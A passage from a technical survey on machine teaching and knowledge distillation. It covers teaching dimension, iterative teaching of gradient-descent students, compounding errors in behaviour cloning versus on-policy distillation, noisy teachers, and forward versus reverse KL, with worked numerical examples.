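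Active learning does not always save this much, because binary search needs a positive and a negative point to search between. Suppose the positive points form a short interval on the line. Until the student finds a positive point, it has little idea where the interval is. If the interval covers 1% of the line, the student needs about 100 random questions on average to hit it. A teacher can show where the interval is with four points, one just inside and one just outside each end.

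### The teaching dimension

If teacher and student could agree on a code, even two points would be more than they need. The teacher could show the single point 0.37, and the student could read its position as the answer. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, exclude such tricks by requiring the examples to work for any student that fits them. A concept, in their terms, is a rule that labels every input, and a concept class $C$ is the set of rules the student considers possible. The teaching dimension of the class is

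$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|,$$

where $T(c)$ contains every set of labelled examples that fits $c$ and no other concept in the class. The minimum is the smallest set that teaches a given concept, and the maximum picks out the concept that needs the most examples. For cut-offs on a finite grid the teaching dimension is 2, one example on each side.

For some classes, a perfect teacher saves almost no examples. Suppose a control panel has 1,000 buttons, and either all of them work or exactly one is broken, which makes 1,001 concepts. The teacher can teach that button 412 is broken with one example, by showing it fail. To teach that all the buttons work, the teacher has to show every one of them working, because each working button rules out only one alternative. The teaching dimension is therefore 1,000, and Goldman and Kearns prove that no class of 1,001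 concepts can have a higher teaching dimension.

But this result is fragile. They show that removing a single concept, "all the buttons work", lowers the teaching dimension from 1,000 to 1. The result also depends on requiring an exact answer. A student that assumed every button worked would be right about at least 999 of them, so it would need no examples at all under the tolerance of 0.001 that we allowed for the cut-off.

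The teacher also has to find the smallest set. Goldman and Kearns show that this is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem. That problem is NP-hard, although a greedy algorithm finds a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. Finding a small teaching set can therefore take far more computation than the student saves by training on it.

### What soft labels change

A hard label contains at most one bit. Ten labels can distinguish 1,024 positions, so the active student needs about ten. The teacher's two labels contain only two bits, so nearly all the information must be in the positions of the two points. Soft labels contain much more information, so the choice of inputs has less to add.

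Suppose the teacher assigns a point $x$ a probability $p$ of being positive, with log-odds $\log(p/(1-p)) = 4x - 2$. Its cut-off is $x = 0.5$, where the log-odds are zero. The student's log-odds are $ax + b$, with $a$ and $b$ unknown. At $x = 0.2$ the teacher gives a probability of 0.231, or log-odds of −1.2, and at $x = 0.9$ it gives 0.832, or log-odds of 1.6. The slope is therefore $(1.6 + 1.2)/0.7 = 4$ and the intercept is $-1.2 - 4 \times 0.2 = -2$, so the student recovers the teacher exactly. Any two distinct points would work, so random selection needs 2 labels instead of about 1,000.

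Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved the general version for linear classifiers with $d$ weights. A student that trains by gradient descent on the teacher's exact probabilities recovers the teacher's weights $w_*$ from $d$ or more random inputs. With fewer, and starting from zero, it ends at

$$\hat{w} = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top w_*,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. This is the projection of the teacher's weights onto the directions that the inputs cover, and it is the closest the student can get without leaving those directions. Each additional input brings the direction of the student's weights closer to the teacher's or leaves it unchanged, which is not true of hard labels.

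The student can be useful well before it has $d$ inputs. Let $p(\theta)$ be the probability that a random input makes an angle of at least $\theta$ with the line through the teacher's weights. Phuong and Lampert show that the expected share of inputs on which the two models disagree is at most

$$p(\beta) + p(\pi/2 - \beta)^n$$

for any angle $\beta$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. If every angle is equally likely, the best choice of $\beta$ gives a bound of 19% for 20 inputs, even if there are 1,000 weights to learn. But this depends heavily on the data. Directions drawn evenly in 1,000 dimensions are nearly all close to perpendicular to the teacher's weights, and the bound then guarantees almost nothing.

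Under Goldman and Kearns's rule, choosing the inputs doesn't help here, because fewer than $d$ exact log-odds always leave infinitely many sets of weights that fit. Choice helps only if the teacher can rely on how the student learns. In the example, we can write each input as the pair $(x, 1)$, so that the teacher's weights are $(4, -2)$. The point $x = -2$ gives the pair $(-2, 1)$, which lies on the same line through the origin as the weights. A student that starts at zero can move only along that line, and fitting the teacher's log-odds of −10 takes it to exactly $(4, -2)$. One label is therefore enough, and the same argument holds in 1,000 dimensions. However, the teacher had to use an input outside the original range of 0 to 1 and had to know the student's starting point.

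Noise makes the choice of inputs matter again. Suppose each of the teacher's log-odds contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The slope the student computes from two points then has a standard error of $0.1\sqrt{2}/|x_1 - x_2|$, which is 0.14 for the points 0 and 1 but 1.4 for 0.45 and 0.55. With many noisy labels, placing half the points at each end of the line gives as accurate a slope as three times as many random points. This saving is useful but much smaller than the one for hard labels.

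Choosing inputs well helps a student more when it cannot represent its teacher exactly (a teacher it can represent exactly is called realizable). Suppose the teacher's log-odds are $8x^2 - 2$, which again puts the cut-off at 0.5, but the student is still limited to a straight line. Fitting exact labels at 0.2 and 0.9 gives the student a cut-off of 0.391, while fitting them at 0.49 and 0.51 gives 0.4999. More random points would not solve the problem, since a least-squares fit of the log-odds to unlimited data puts the cut-off at 0.417. However, the student taught near the cut-off is less accurate far from it. At $x = 0.9$, its log-odds are 3.2, while the teacher's are 4.5. The best inputs therefore depend on which part of the teacher's behaviour we want the student to get right.

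Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, analyse a weaker student that sees only some of the teacher's input variables. With inputs from the same distribution, it converges to the same weights whether it trains on hard labels or on an ideal teacher's probabilities. The probabilities only get it there faster, by removing the noise that comes from the luck of each label. The remaining noise in the gradient at the student's best weights $\gamma^*$ is

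$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q(v) - p_T(x))^2\, v v^\top\big],$$

where $v$ is the part of the input $x$ that the student sees, $q$ is the best student's prediction and $p_T$ is the teacher's. This is zero if the student can match the teacher everywhere. Otherwise it depends on which inputs the student trains on, and better labels cannot remove it.

### Choosing the next gradient step

Most students do not solve equations. They take many small gradient steps, so a teacher might do better to choose each example according to where the student is now. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, give the teacher complete knowledge of the student's current weights $w_t$, its loss $\ell$, its learning rate $\eta$ and the target weights $w^*$. After one step on an example, the squared distance to the target is

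$$\|w_{t+1} - w^*\|^2 = \|w_t - w^*\|^2 + \eta^2 \underbrace{\|\nabla \ell\|^2}_{\text{difficulty}} - 2\eta\, \underbrace{\langle w_t - w^*, \nabla \ell\rangle}_{\text{usefulness}}.$$

The teacher picks the example with the lowest $\eta^2 \times \text{difficulty} - 2\eta \times \text{usefulness}$. The difficulty term penalises large steps, and the usefulness term rewards steps toward the target.

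We can apply this to the teacher with log-odds $4x - 2$. The student starts at $(0, 0)$, the target is $(4, -2)$, and the squared distance between them is 20. The student minimises half the squared error in the log-odds, with a learning rate of 0.2.

| Input $x$ | Teacher's log-odds | Difficulty | Usefulness | Squared distance after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 18.56 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.00 |
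| 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 18.72 |
| −2 | −10 | 500 | 100 | 0.00 |

The point 0 is a better example than 1, even though the student's error is the same size at both and the gradient is larger at 1. This is because the correction at 1 also raises the intercept, which should fall. A rule that selects the largest errors or gradients would not rank 0 above 1. The single point in the last row is enough to teach the student everything, and at this learning rate it takes one step.

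An input like −2 exists at every stage if the teacher can construct any input it likes. It uses $\hat{x} = \gamma(w_t - w^*)$ for some number $\gamma$, so that the gradient lies on the straight line between the student and the target. The step then multiplies the distance by $1 - \eta\gamma\ell'$, where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's output. The distance shrinks without overshooting as long as

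$$0 < \gamma \ell' \le \frac{1}{\eta}.$$

If each step halves the distance, ten steps reduce it about a thousandfold. Liu and colleagues call this exponential speed-up because the number of examples grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. They prove it for linear students with squared, logistic or hinge loss. A teacher limited to an existing pool of inputs can also achieve this speed-up, though with more examples, if it can rescale the inputs and they cover enough directions.

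In fixed-input distillation from a realizable teacher, exact soft labels make every gradient vanish at the target, so even random examples shrink the distance exponentially at a constant learning rate. The usual comparison, in which the number of steps with random examples grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, is therefore too pessimistic here. In the example, random inputs between 0 and 1 would take several hundred steps to reduce the distance a thousandfold, far more than the one step needed with a well-chosen input. Choosing inputs well thus improves the exponential rate without changing the kind of growth.

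In experiments on artificial data, students with this teacher converged much faster than students given random examples. They also beat students given the same selected examples in random order, so the order mattered as well as the selection. On handwritten digits, the teacher started with easy images and gradually moved to harder ones.

The largest test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The teacher taught only the last layer of an image classifier whose other layers were already trained, and the target was a last layer produced by ordinary training. The student converged faster and sometimes ended with slightly better test accuracy than that layer. But the speedup is measured in steps, and at each step the teacher has to examine the whole pool to choose one example.

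### When the teacher cannot see the weights

A teacher rarely has access to the student's weights in a form it can use. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) considers a teacher that represents inputs differently from the student and can learn about the student only by asking for its outputs on some inputs. The teacher estimates the weights that would produce those outputs, then selects the next example as though the student had those weights.

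The number of questions an exam needs depends on how much information the student's answers contain. If the student returns log-odds or probabilities, $d$ questions determine $d$ weights exactly, by the argument from the two-point example with the roles reversed. If the student returns only "positive" or "negative", the number of questions grows roughly with $d^2\log(1/\epsilon)$, and the teacher also needs to know the overall size of the weights, because doubling them all changes none of the answers. One exam is enough when the two representations differ only by a rotation, since the teacher can then calculate every later update. Otherwise, the teacher has to test the student again at every step, though it can reuse the same questions. A student that randomly forgets some of what it has learned also needs repeated exams.

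Liu and colleagues showed that the exponential speed-up survives in most of these settings, but they could not prove it for a teacher limited to a pool of existing inputs and yes-or-no answers. When they taught a student to tell handwritten 7s from 9s, yes-or-no exams gave nearly the same convergence as full knowledge of the weights. However, the plots for this case leave out the exams, and the student had only 24 features, which in the favourable case means only 24 questions. A student with a billion weights would need a billion questions, and even that figure holds only if the student is linear.

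### Random inputs with chosen labels

Searching a pool at every step is the expensive part of iterative teaching. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis*, avoid it by taking inputs at random and having the teacher choose the label instead. For a linear student with squared loss, the label that brings the weights closest to the target after one step is

$$y = (1 - \lambda)\,\langle w_t, x\rangle + \lambda\,\langle w^*, x\rangle, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\eta\|x\|^2}.$$

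This is a mixture of what the student currently predicts and what the target would predict. When the learning rate is high, $\lambda$ is below one, and the label includes only part of the correction so that the student does not overshoot. When the learning rate is low, $\lambda$ is above one, and the label is larger than the full correction. In the running example, at $x = 1$, the teacher's log-odds are 2 but the best label is 5. A step with this label reduces the squared distance to 18, compared with 18.72 for a step with the true value.

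Liu and colleagues treat ordinary distillation as a special case in which the labels come from the teacher's probabilities and do not depend on the student's current state. They prove that chosen labels can also give exponential convergence. When the label is a single number, though, choosing it can only lengthen or shorten the gradient, so it acts like a separate learning rate for each example. In one of their theorems, adjusting the size of each step until the loss falls enough gives exponential convergence without any knowledge of the target weights. This weakens the argument for a teacher, because an optimisation algorithm can make such adjustments by itself. They reply that knowing the target makes the right step size easier to set and that labels with many components allow finer control.

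The method converged faster than training on random examples with their true labels, both for linear students and for a two-layer network that distinguished 3s from 5s. For the network, letting the teacher choose any label worked far better than selecting inputs and keeping their true labels. When the teacher had to label each digit either "3" or "5", most of the labels it changed were for digits that people would also find ambiguous.

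### When it helps to watch the student

A teacher can sometimes choose examples for a particular student without observing it. In the 2017 method, the student's updates are deterministic, so a teacher that knows the starting weights could compute the sequence of examples in advance. In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) use this observation to ask when feedback reduces the number of examples needed. Their student keeps a hypothesis that fits every example so far and replaces it when a new example contradicts it.

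Feedback does not reduce the number of examples needed if the student's preferences among the remaining hypotheses never change. It can help only when those preferences depend on the student's current hypothesis and the student is indifferent between some of the options. The teacher then cannot predict which hypothesis the student will adopt, and the best next example depends on which one the student adopts.

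Feedback from the student can greatly reduce the number of examples a teacher needs. In one problem, the student has to find one or two rectangles on a grid and prefers to move as few edges as possible. Without feedback, the worst-case number of examples is higher by a factor that grows at least as fast as $m/\log m$, where $m$ is the number of cells inside the student's first guess. A teacher who knows every random choice in a neural network's training could in principle predict how it will go, but would have to train a copy to do so. Testing the actual student normally takes much less computation.

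Feedback also protects against errors in the teacher's model of the student. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies a student that gives each hypothesis a score and multiplies that score by $1 - \eta$ whenever an example contradicts the hypothesis, where $\eta$ is a kind of learning rate. If the teacher's estimates of the initial scores are wrong by up to 50% in either direction, the student's final error is at most three times the target, for instance 0.003 for a target of 0.001.

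Mistakes about the learning rate are much worse, because they compound. Suppose the teacher assumes $\eta = 0.9$ when the true value is 0.5. After three contradictions it expects a wrong hypothesis to have 0.1% of its original score, but the hypothesis still has 12.5%, so the teacher stops too early. Devidze and colleagues prove that for any given misjudgement of the learning rate, the student's error on some problems is at least one half, no better than guessing. A teacher that underestimates the rate shows far more examples than the student needs.

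In a simulation on 160 images of moths and butterflies, errors in the initial scores, missing labels and slightly wrong features did little damage, but overestimating the student's learning rate could leave it with a high error. Most of the harm came from stopping at the wrong time rather than from choosing the wrong examples. Measuring the student's progress and continuing until it is good enough fixes this, and error-driven methods do so by testing the student after each round.

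### What fails for large networks

Almost all of these guarantees require target weights for the student. In distillation, nobody knows these weights in advance, and finding them would mean training the student, which would make the teaching unnecessary. There is also more than one possible target, because swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. A student can therefore be far from one target and still produce the same outputs.

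The loss of a large network is not convex, so a step that brings the weights closer to a good solution can temporarily make the outputs worse. The linear proofs also assume that each input has a fixed representation, but a network's internal features change during training. The CIFAR-10 experiment avoided this by teaching only the last layer. A teacher can also rescale a vector or point it in any direction, but cannot do the same to a mathematics question. In their 2021 paper, Liu and colleagues list larger scale and weaker assumptions about the student among the open problems.

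A practical teacher therefore has to estimate usefulness from outputs alone. The 2017 work on iterative teaching offers one way to do this. If the loss is convex, the usefulness of an example is at least

$$\ell(\langle w_t, x\rangle, y) - \ell(\langle w^*, x\rangle, y),$$

which is the student's loss minus the loss of a model with the target weights. The teacher can compute this without seeing the student's weights, by using its own loss for the second term. It closely resembles the gap between teacher and student scores that IOA uses to find deficient skills. But the guarantee disappears when the loss is not convex, and the estimate did poorly even for one of the linear students, a support vector machine. For a large network, a wide gap shows that the student has something to learn from the teacher on that question, but not that training on it will bring the student closer to the teacher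 elsewhere.

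## Whether recorded answers are enough for long outputs

Most examples in the previous section called for one prediction at a time, but a language model makes hundreds in a row. The horizon, $H$, is the number of successive decisions, which for a language model is the length of the answer in tokens. An old argument for on-policy training is that the errors of a student that copies recorded behaviour can grow with the square of $H$. Whether they do depends on how the student trains, and theorists have since proposed other reasons why feedback on the student's own text helps.

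### How errors compound

Suppose that a student trained on recorded answers has a probability $\epsilon$ of disagreeing with the teacher at each token of the teacher's text. In the worst case, its first mistake leads to a prefix unlike anything in training, and it gets every later token wrong as well. A mistake at step $t$ then costs $H - t + 1$ tokens, so the expected number of wrong tokens is at most

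$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon\,(H - t + 1) = \frac{\epsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

Ross and colleagues give the simpler bound $\epsilon H^2$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, their bound is 10 wrong tokens and the sum is about 5.

A student can come close to this worst case on a very simple task. Say it reads a string of digits and keeps track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It works out each answer from the new digit and its previous answer, and makes a mistake with probability 0.001. During training the previous answer is always correct. In use, one mistake makes all later answers wrong until another mistake happens to cancel it. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for sequences of this kind,

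$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1 - (1-2\epsilon)^{H+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

which gives 4.7 wrong answers in 100.

Now suppose the student trains on the states it reaches itself, as in DAgger, and disagrees with the teacher there at a rate of $\epsilon$. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. We can compare the two by starting with an answer the student writes alone and replacing its decisions with the teacher's one at a time, from the last to the first. Each replacement lowers the cost by at most $u$, and only when the two disagree, so after all $H$ replacements the expected cost has fallen by at most $u\epsilon H$. With $u = 1$, this bound is 0.1 wrong tokens instead of 10.

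Mistakes are recoverable when $u$ is small. In the odd-or-even task, a teacher that can recount from the beginning gets the next answer right, so $u$ is 1. If the teacher sees only the previous answer, it carries the mistake forward, so $u$ can be as large as $H$, which brings the bound back to 10. The comparison also slightly overstates the benefit of interaction, because it uses the same $\epsilon$ for the teacher's text and the student's. A low error rate is harder to reach on the student's text, and the number of rounds in DAgger's guarantee grows roughly in proportion to $uH$.

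### Copying without a penalty for length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that copying can avoid the quadratic cost. Their student minimises the log loss, which is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the teacher's recorded actions. They assume that the teacher is realizable, so the student is able to match it exactly. If the teacher is also deterministic, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

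$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of complete recorded answers, $R$ is the highest total reward for one answer, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of students that training could produce. $H$ does not appear in the bound. If each answer is simply right or wrong, $R$ is 1. With 10,000 recorded answers, a million possible students and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is then at most 1.4 percentage points, whether the answers have 100 tokens or 10,000.

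The proof counts whole answers instead of tokens. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the student would depart from the teacher's answer somewhere in the answer. Until the first departure, their text is the same, so $\rho$ is the same whether we measure it on the teacher's answers or on the student's. An answer with no departure earns the teacher's reward, and one with a departure loses at most $R$, so the student's expected reward is at most $R\rho$ below the teacher's. The log loss measures how likely the student is to produce each complete recorded answer, and minimising it makes $\rho$ shrink like $\log|\Pi|/n$.

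This does not contradict the older bound. Two students could both disagree with the teacher on 0.1% of tokens in 100-token answers. One gets every token wrong in one answer out of 1,000, an average of 0.1 wrong tokens per answer. The other makes a single early mistake in one answer out of ten, and if that ruins the rest of the answer, the average is close to 10. A bound that starts from the per-token error rate, which is the same for both, has to allow for the worse student. Training on enough complete answers with the log loss limits the share of answers that contain any mistake, which makes the worse student unlikely.

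The reward's scale must also stay fixed as outputs get longer. If every wrong token counts, $R$ equals $H$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth in general, even with interaction. Language models use the same parameters at every position. If each position had separate parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with $H$, and interaction could help again.

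Language models usually sample their answers, so they are not deterministic. For such teachers, the bound on the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes about four times as many recorded answers. The bound still does not depend explicitly on output length when $R$ is fixed, and no interactive method improves on it for every class of students.

Foster and colleagues found that longer episodes did not make copying noticeably worse in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, but did make it worse on a task that involved closing brackets in the right order. For the bracket task, the teacher network had to be more complex to handle longer sequences, so length mattered indirectly, by making the teacher harder to represent.

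Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested the theory on language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They made each teacher by applying reinforcement learning to a base model and used the original model as the student, which guarantees that the student can represent the teacher. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, fine-tuning on the teacher's recorded answers matched the teacher's accuracy. On-policy distillation was no more accurate and learned no faster.

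Copying fell well short when the recorded answers came from elsewhere, such as a much larger DeepSeek model that solved over 95% of school arithmetic problems. This part of the experiment had no on-policy student for comparison, so it doesn't show that interaction would fix the problem.

### When the recordings contain errors

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, start from a different reading of the evidence. They point to reports that on-policy distillation beats copying even when teacher and student share an architecture, which is the situation in which Zhang and colleagues found no advantage. Their explanation is that the teacher's text contains errors and we want the student to do better than that text. They model the teacher as

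$$\pi_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu,$$

where $\pi^*$ is a clean expert, $\nu$ is noise and $\eta$ is the probability that noise replaces the expert at any step. To come within $\Delta$ of the clean expert, a student that learns from recordings needs on the order of

$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\Delta}$$

recorded answers, and in the worst case no method that uses only recordings can avoid exponential growth with $H$. The table gives the value of the factor that depends on noise and length.

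| Noise per token | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 7.6 | 24,000 |
| 5% | 190 | 32,000 | $2 \times 10^{22}$ |

This happens because noise changes the path as well as the label. A recording stays on the expert's path for all $H$ steps with probability $(1-\eta)^H$. After the first error, the recording covers situations the clean expert would never have reached, so only a tiny share of long recordings contain information about the last steps of a correct answer. With interaction, the student can follow a correct path itself and ask the teacher about each step. Some replies are wrong, but they don't push the student off the path, and repeated queries average out the errors.

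Sriraman and colleagues prove that the interactive method needs at most on the order of $H^2\log|\Pi|/\big(\Delta^2(1-\eta)^2\big)$ rounds. Doubling the length from 100 to 200 tokens multiplies this bound by four at any noise level, but at 5% noise it multiplies the requirement for copying by about 170. These are worst-case growth rates, and the interactive method's rate has a worse dependence on $\Delta$. Recorded answers become a serious problem only when $\eta$ is well above $1/H$, so that a typical answer contains several errors.

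If the goal is only to match the noisy teacher, Foster and colleagues' result applies and copying carries no exponential penalty.

Both bounds assume that the student knows $\eta$ and $\nu$ exactly, that one of a finite set of possible students matches the clean expert, and that the noise follows the formula. The exponent $H+2$ also requires that the noise not put far more weight than the expert and student do on the actions they use, which is always true when both are deterministic. Sriraman and colleagues have a separate result for unknown noise with a deterministic expert. If noise is present at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time and never gives any one action a probability above $\rho$ (here a property of the noise), the number of rounds grows with $1/(1-\alpha(1+\rho))^2$ and does not depend on $H$. For 20% noise spread evenly over seven digits, that factor is only 1.7.

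The test task was adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with the model writing out every running total. At each step there was a 20% chance that a random digit replaced the correct total, and after the first wrong total all later ones were random. Only about 0.29% of the recorded answers, some 8,800 out of 3 million, were free of errors. A student trained to copy the recorded answers learned nothing, and neither did one trained with standard on-policy distillation. The version suggested by the theory, called NAIL, reached perfect accuracy. It has the student write its most likely token at each step instead of sampling one, which keeps the student from leaving the correct path by chance.

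So interaction alone was not enough in this test. The noise was unusually harsh, because a mistake by the student also made all later feedback random. When the recordings were clean, the student learned fastest by copying them.

A second test used GSM8K school arithmetic problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as the student. At a temperature of 1 the teacher solved 59.9% of the problems, but at 4 it wrote gibberish and solved none. The student solved 9.1% before training, and none after learning from this noisy teacher by either copying or standard on-policy distillation. According to the main text, only the reverse-KL version of NAIL still worked, but according to the appendix, the forward-KL version also improved on the untrained student.

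Raising the temperature doesn't change which token has the highest probability, so the teacher's probabilities after a sensible prefix can still be useful even when the text it samples is worthless. In practice, someone with this teacher would record its answers at a lower temperature.

At a temperature of 1, copying still did much worse than the interactive methods, the best of which reached about 40%. High-temperature noise cannot explain this difference. A more likely reason is that the student, which had about a quarter as many parameters as its teacher, could not represent the teacher.

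### Students that cannot copy the teacher

The penalty for length can return when the teacher is not realizable. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Rohatgi and colleagues that ordinary next-token training can leave a larger gap between student and teacher over whole answers than the best available student would have. The ratio between the two gaps can grow at least in proportion to $H$.

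Zhang and colleagues show that copying can also fail without any accumulation of errors. They treat a whole answer as one decision, so $H$ is 1. Suppose a teacher nearly always solves a problem with a short argument that the student cannot reproduce, and writes out a longer solution that the student could learn only once in 1,000 answers. The recordings then contain very little the student can use. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between the probability that the best available student gives an answer and the probability that the teacher gives it. In the worst case, the shortfall after $N$ recorded answers is at least on the order of

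$$\min\Big\{1,\; \frac{C\log|\Pi|}{N}\Big\}.$$

In this example $C$ is 1,000, so the student may need about 1,000 times as many recordings as it would if the teacher always wrote the longer solution. An interactive student can try the longer solution itself and have the teacher score it.

But the teacher has to give higher scores to the right answers among those the student can produce. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which answers are points on a plane, and those above the horizontal axis are correct. The teacher's answers are scattered around $(-2, 2)$ with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. One student can move the centre of its answers only along the vertical axis. Minimising reverse KL puts the centre at $(0, 2)$, where 97.7% of the student's answers are correct. Another student can move its centre only along the diagonal where the two coordinates are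 equal. Minimising reverse KL puts that centre at $(0, 0)$, where half the answers are correct, although the student could do much better further up the diagonal.

A student can also be useful without closely resembling its teacher. Zhang and colleagues used two years of competition problems to compare DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it. The models' accuracy differed by 5.5 percentage points, but 30% of one model's answers would have had to move to a different length group to match the other's distribution of lengths.

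In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) turn this into a different training goal. Suppose a teacher can solve a problem by algebra or by geometry, and its choice depends on details of the wording that don't affect whether it succeeds. The student has to learn the rule behind that choice to copy the teacher, but it only needs to know that both methods work to get the same reward. That information is in the teacher's value function, which gives the expected reward from taking an action and then letting the teacher continue.

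Their algorithm, OVI, learns one step of the task at a time:

1. Run the student through the steps it has already learned, and ask the teacher what it would do in the situations that come up.
2. From a set of candidate value functions, pick the one that makes the teacher's actions look best compared with the student's.
3. Raise the probability of the actions that this function rates highly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, average the resulting policies, and move on to the next step of the task.

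The student has to do well under whichever candidate value function is least favourable to it, so it also does well under the teacher's true value function if that is among the candidates. The number of teacher queries in the guarantee grows with $H^5/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the allowed shortfall, so doubling the length $H$ multiplies the number by 32. A variant reduces the growth to $H^3/\Delta^2$.

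Viano and colleagues prove that recordings cannot replace interaction here. Even for a task with two steps and two candidate value functions, any method that uses only recordings may need on the order of $X/\Delta$ of them, where $X$ is the number of possible situations. A student that doesn't copy the teacher's arbitrary choices can reach situations the teacher never visits, and the recordings don't show what to do there. In the tasks they use for the proof, OVI needs only one query outside the situations the teacher visits.

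They also ran four simulated control tasks with a teacher network 64 units wide and students between 2 and 64 units wide. Copying and DAgger both did well at full width but got worse as the student shrank, while OVI still performed well with two units. This is good evidence for learning values through interaction, but weaker evidence for standard on-policy distillation, which matches the teacher's probabilities and so is more like DAgger than OVI.

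### Averaging several teachers

The choice of KL direction has consequences of its own over long answers. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, study a student that learns from several teachers. With teacher $i$ given weight $w_i$, forward KL leads to the arithmetic average of their probabilities for an answer $y$, and reverse KL leads to a geometric average:

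$$\pi_F(y) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(y), \qquad \pi_R(y) \propto \prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

They pair forward KL with recorded answers and reverse KL with the student's own, but these averages depend only on the KL direction.

Suppose there are ten possible answers and one is right. Two teachers, an expert and another, have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The expert gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. Both teachers spread the rest of their probability evenly over the nine wrong answers.

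| Second teacher's probability for the right answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no information) | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 89.1% | 94.0% |
| $10^{-18}$ | 89.1% | 49.8% |
| $10^{-30}$ | 89.1% | 5.9% |

Reverse KL keeps more of the expert's knowledge when the other teacher is uninformative, which may help explain why on-policy distillation often causes less forgetting. But a single misleading teacher can suppress the right answer even if that teacher has a small weight. Long answers can have probabilities as low as $10^{-18}$ because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a teacher gives each token of the right answer half the probability of the matching token in a wrong one, the right answer is about $10^{18}$ times less likely than the wrong one after 60 tokens.

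Long answers cause trouble even when the second teacher is only uninformative. In another of Di and colleagues' examples, each token is $a$ or $b$, and the expert starts with the correct token, $a$, 99% of the time. After $a$, it chooses $a$ with 99% probability at every token. After $b$, it chooses $a$ and $b$ with equal probability, as the second teacher always does. The weights are again 0.9 and 0.1.

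Under forward KL, the student starts with $a$ 94% of the time at any length. Under reverse KL, it does so 98% of the time for a single token, 85% for 40 tokens and 11% for 100. This share falls because the geometric average makes unlikely answers relatively more likely, and a great many unlikely answers start with $b$.

The result applies to a student that minimises reverse KL over complete answers. The simpler method in current use updates each token using only that token's score. It would average the two teachers separately at each prefix, so the first token would stay at 98% however long the answer was. Leaving later scores out of the update biases the gradient, but in this example the bias helps the student.

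### Guarantees for reverse KL

Liu, Wei and Zimmert ask how many answers a student needs to get close to its teacher in reverse KL, even if it cannot match the teacher exactly. With $L(\pi)$ for the reverse KL over complete answers and $\hat\pi$ for the student that training produces, their guarantees have the form

$$L(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C_{\text{app}}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi} L(\pi) \;+\; C_{\text{est}}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

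The first term depends on how well the best available student performs, and more answers do not reduce it. The second term shrinks as the number of answers $n$ grows. If the teacher's full probabilities are available at each prefix, the best possible values of both coefficients are proportional to a constant $B$, whether the teacher or the student generates the text. $B$ limits how much of the total gap can come from a few very bad answers. So reverse KL does not inherently require on-policy text, although the offline method that achieves this rate is a new algorithm, not ordinary fine-tuning.

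This formula doesn't contain $H$ either, but $B$ can depend on $H$. If the gap at each token is at most $G$, the assumption holds with $B = HG$ (or 1, if that is larger). For example, a limit of 0.1 per token gives $B = 100$ for a 1,000-token answer.

On-policy text can be at a disadvantage when the teacher provides only its probability for each token in the text. The lower bound on $C_{\text{est}}$ then includes an extra factor of $m/\log(em)$, where $m$ can be as large as the vocabulary. This factor is about 130 for $m = 1{,}000$ and 8,000 for $m = 100{,}000$. It does not apply to teacher-generated text, because the teacher's high-probability tokens tend to appear there, including ones the student rarely generates.

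Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in common on-policy objectives, which score every candidate student on text that earlier students wrote. A bad student may often reach a prefix that a good student would almost never reach but would handle very badly. If training starts with the bad student, the good student scores worse on the bad student's text, and training can keep the bad one indefinitely. Their proof uses only two steps and two candidates. A neural network may not get stuck this way, because it can change gradually instead of jumping between two options.

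Their remedy is to reduce the weight of a prefix that the candidate would reach less often than the student that wrote it. For a candidate $\pi$ and a prefix $s$ written by student $\pi_t$, the weight is

$$\min\Big\{1,\; \frac{P^{\pi}(s)}{P^{\pi_t}(s)}\Big\},$$

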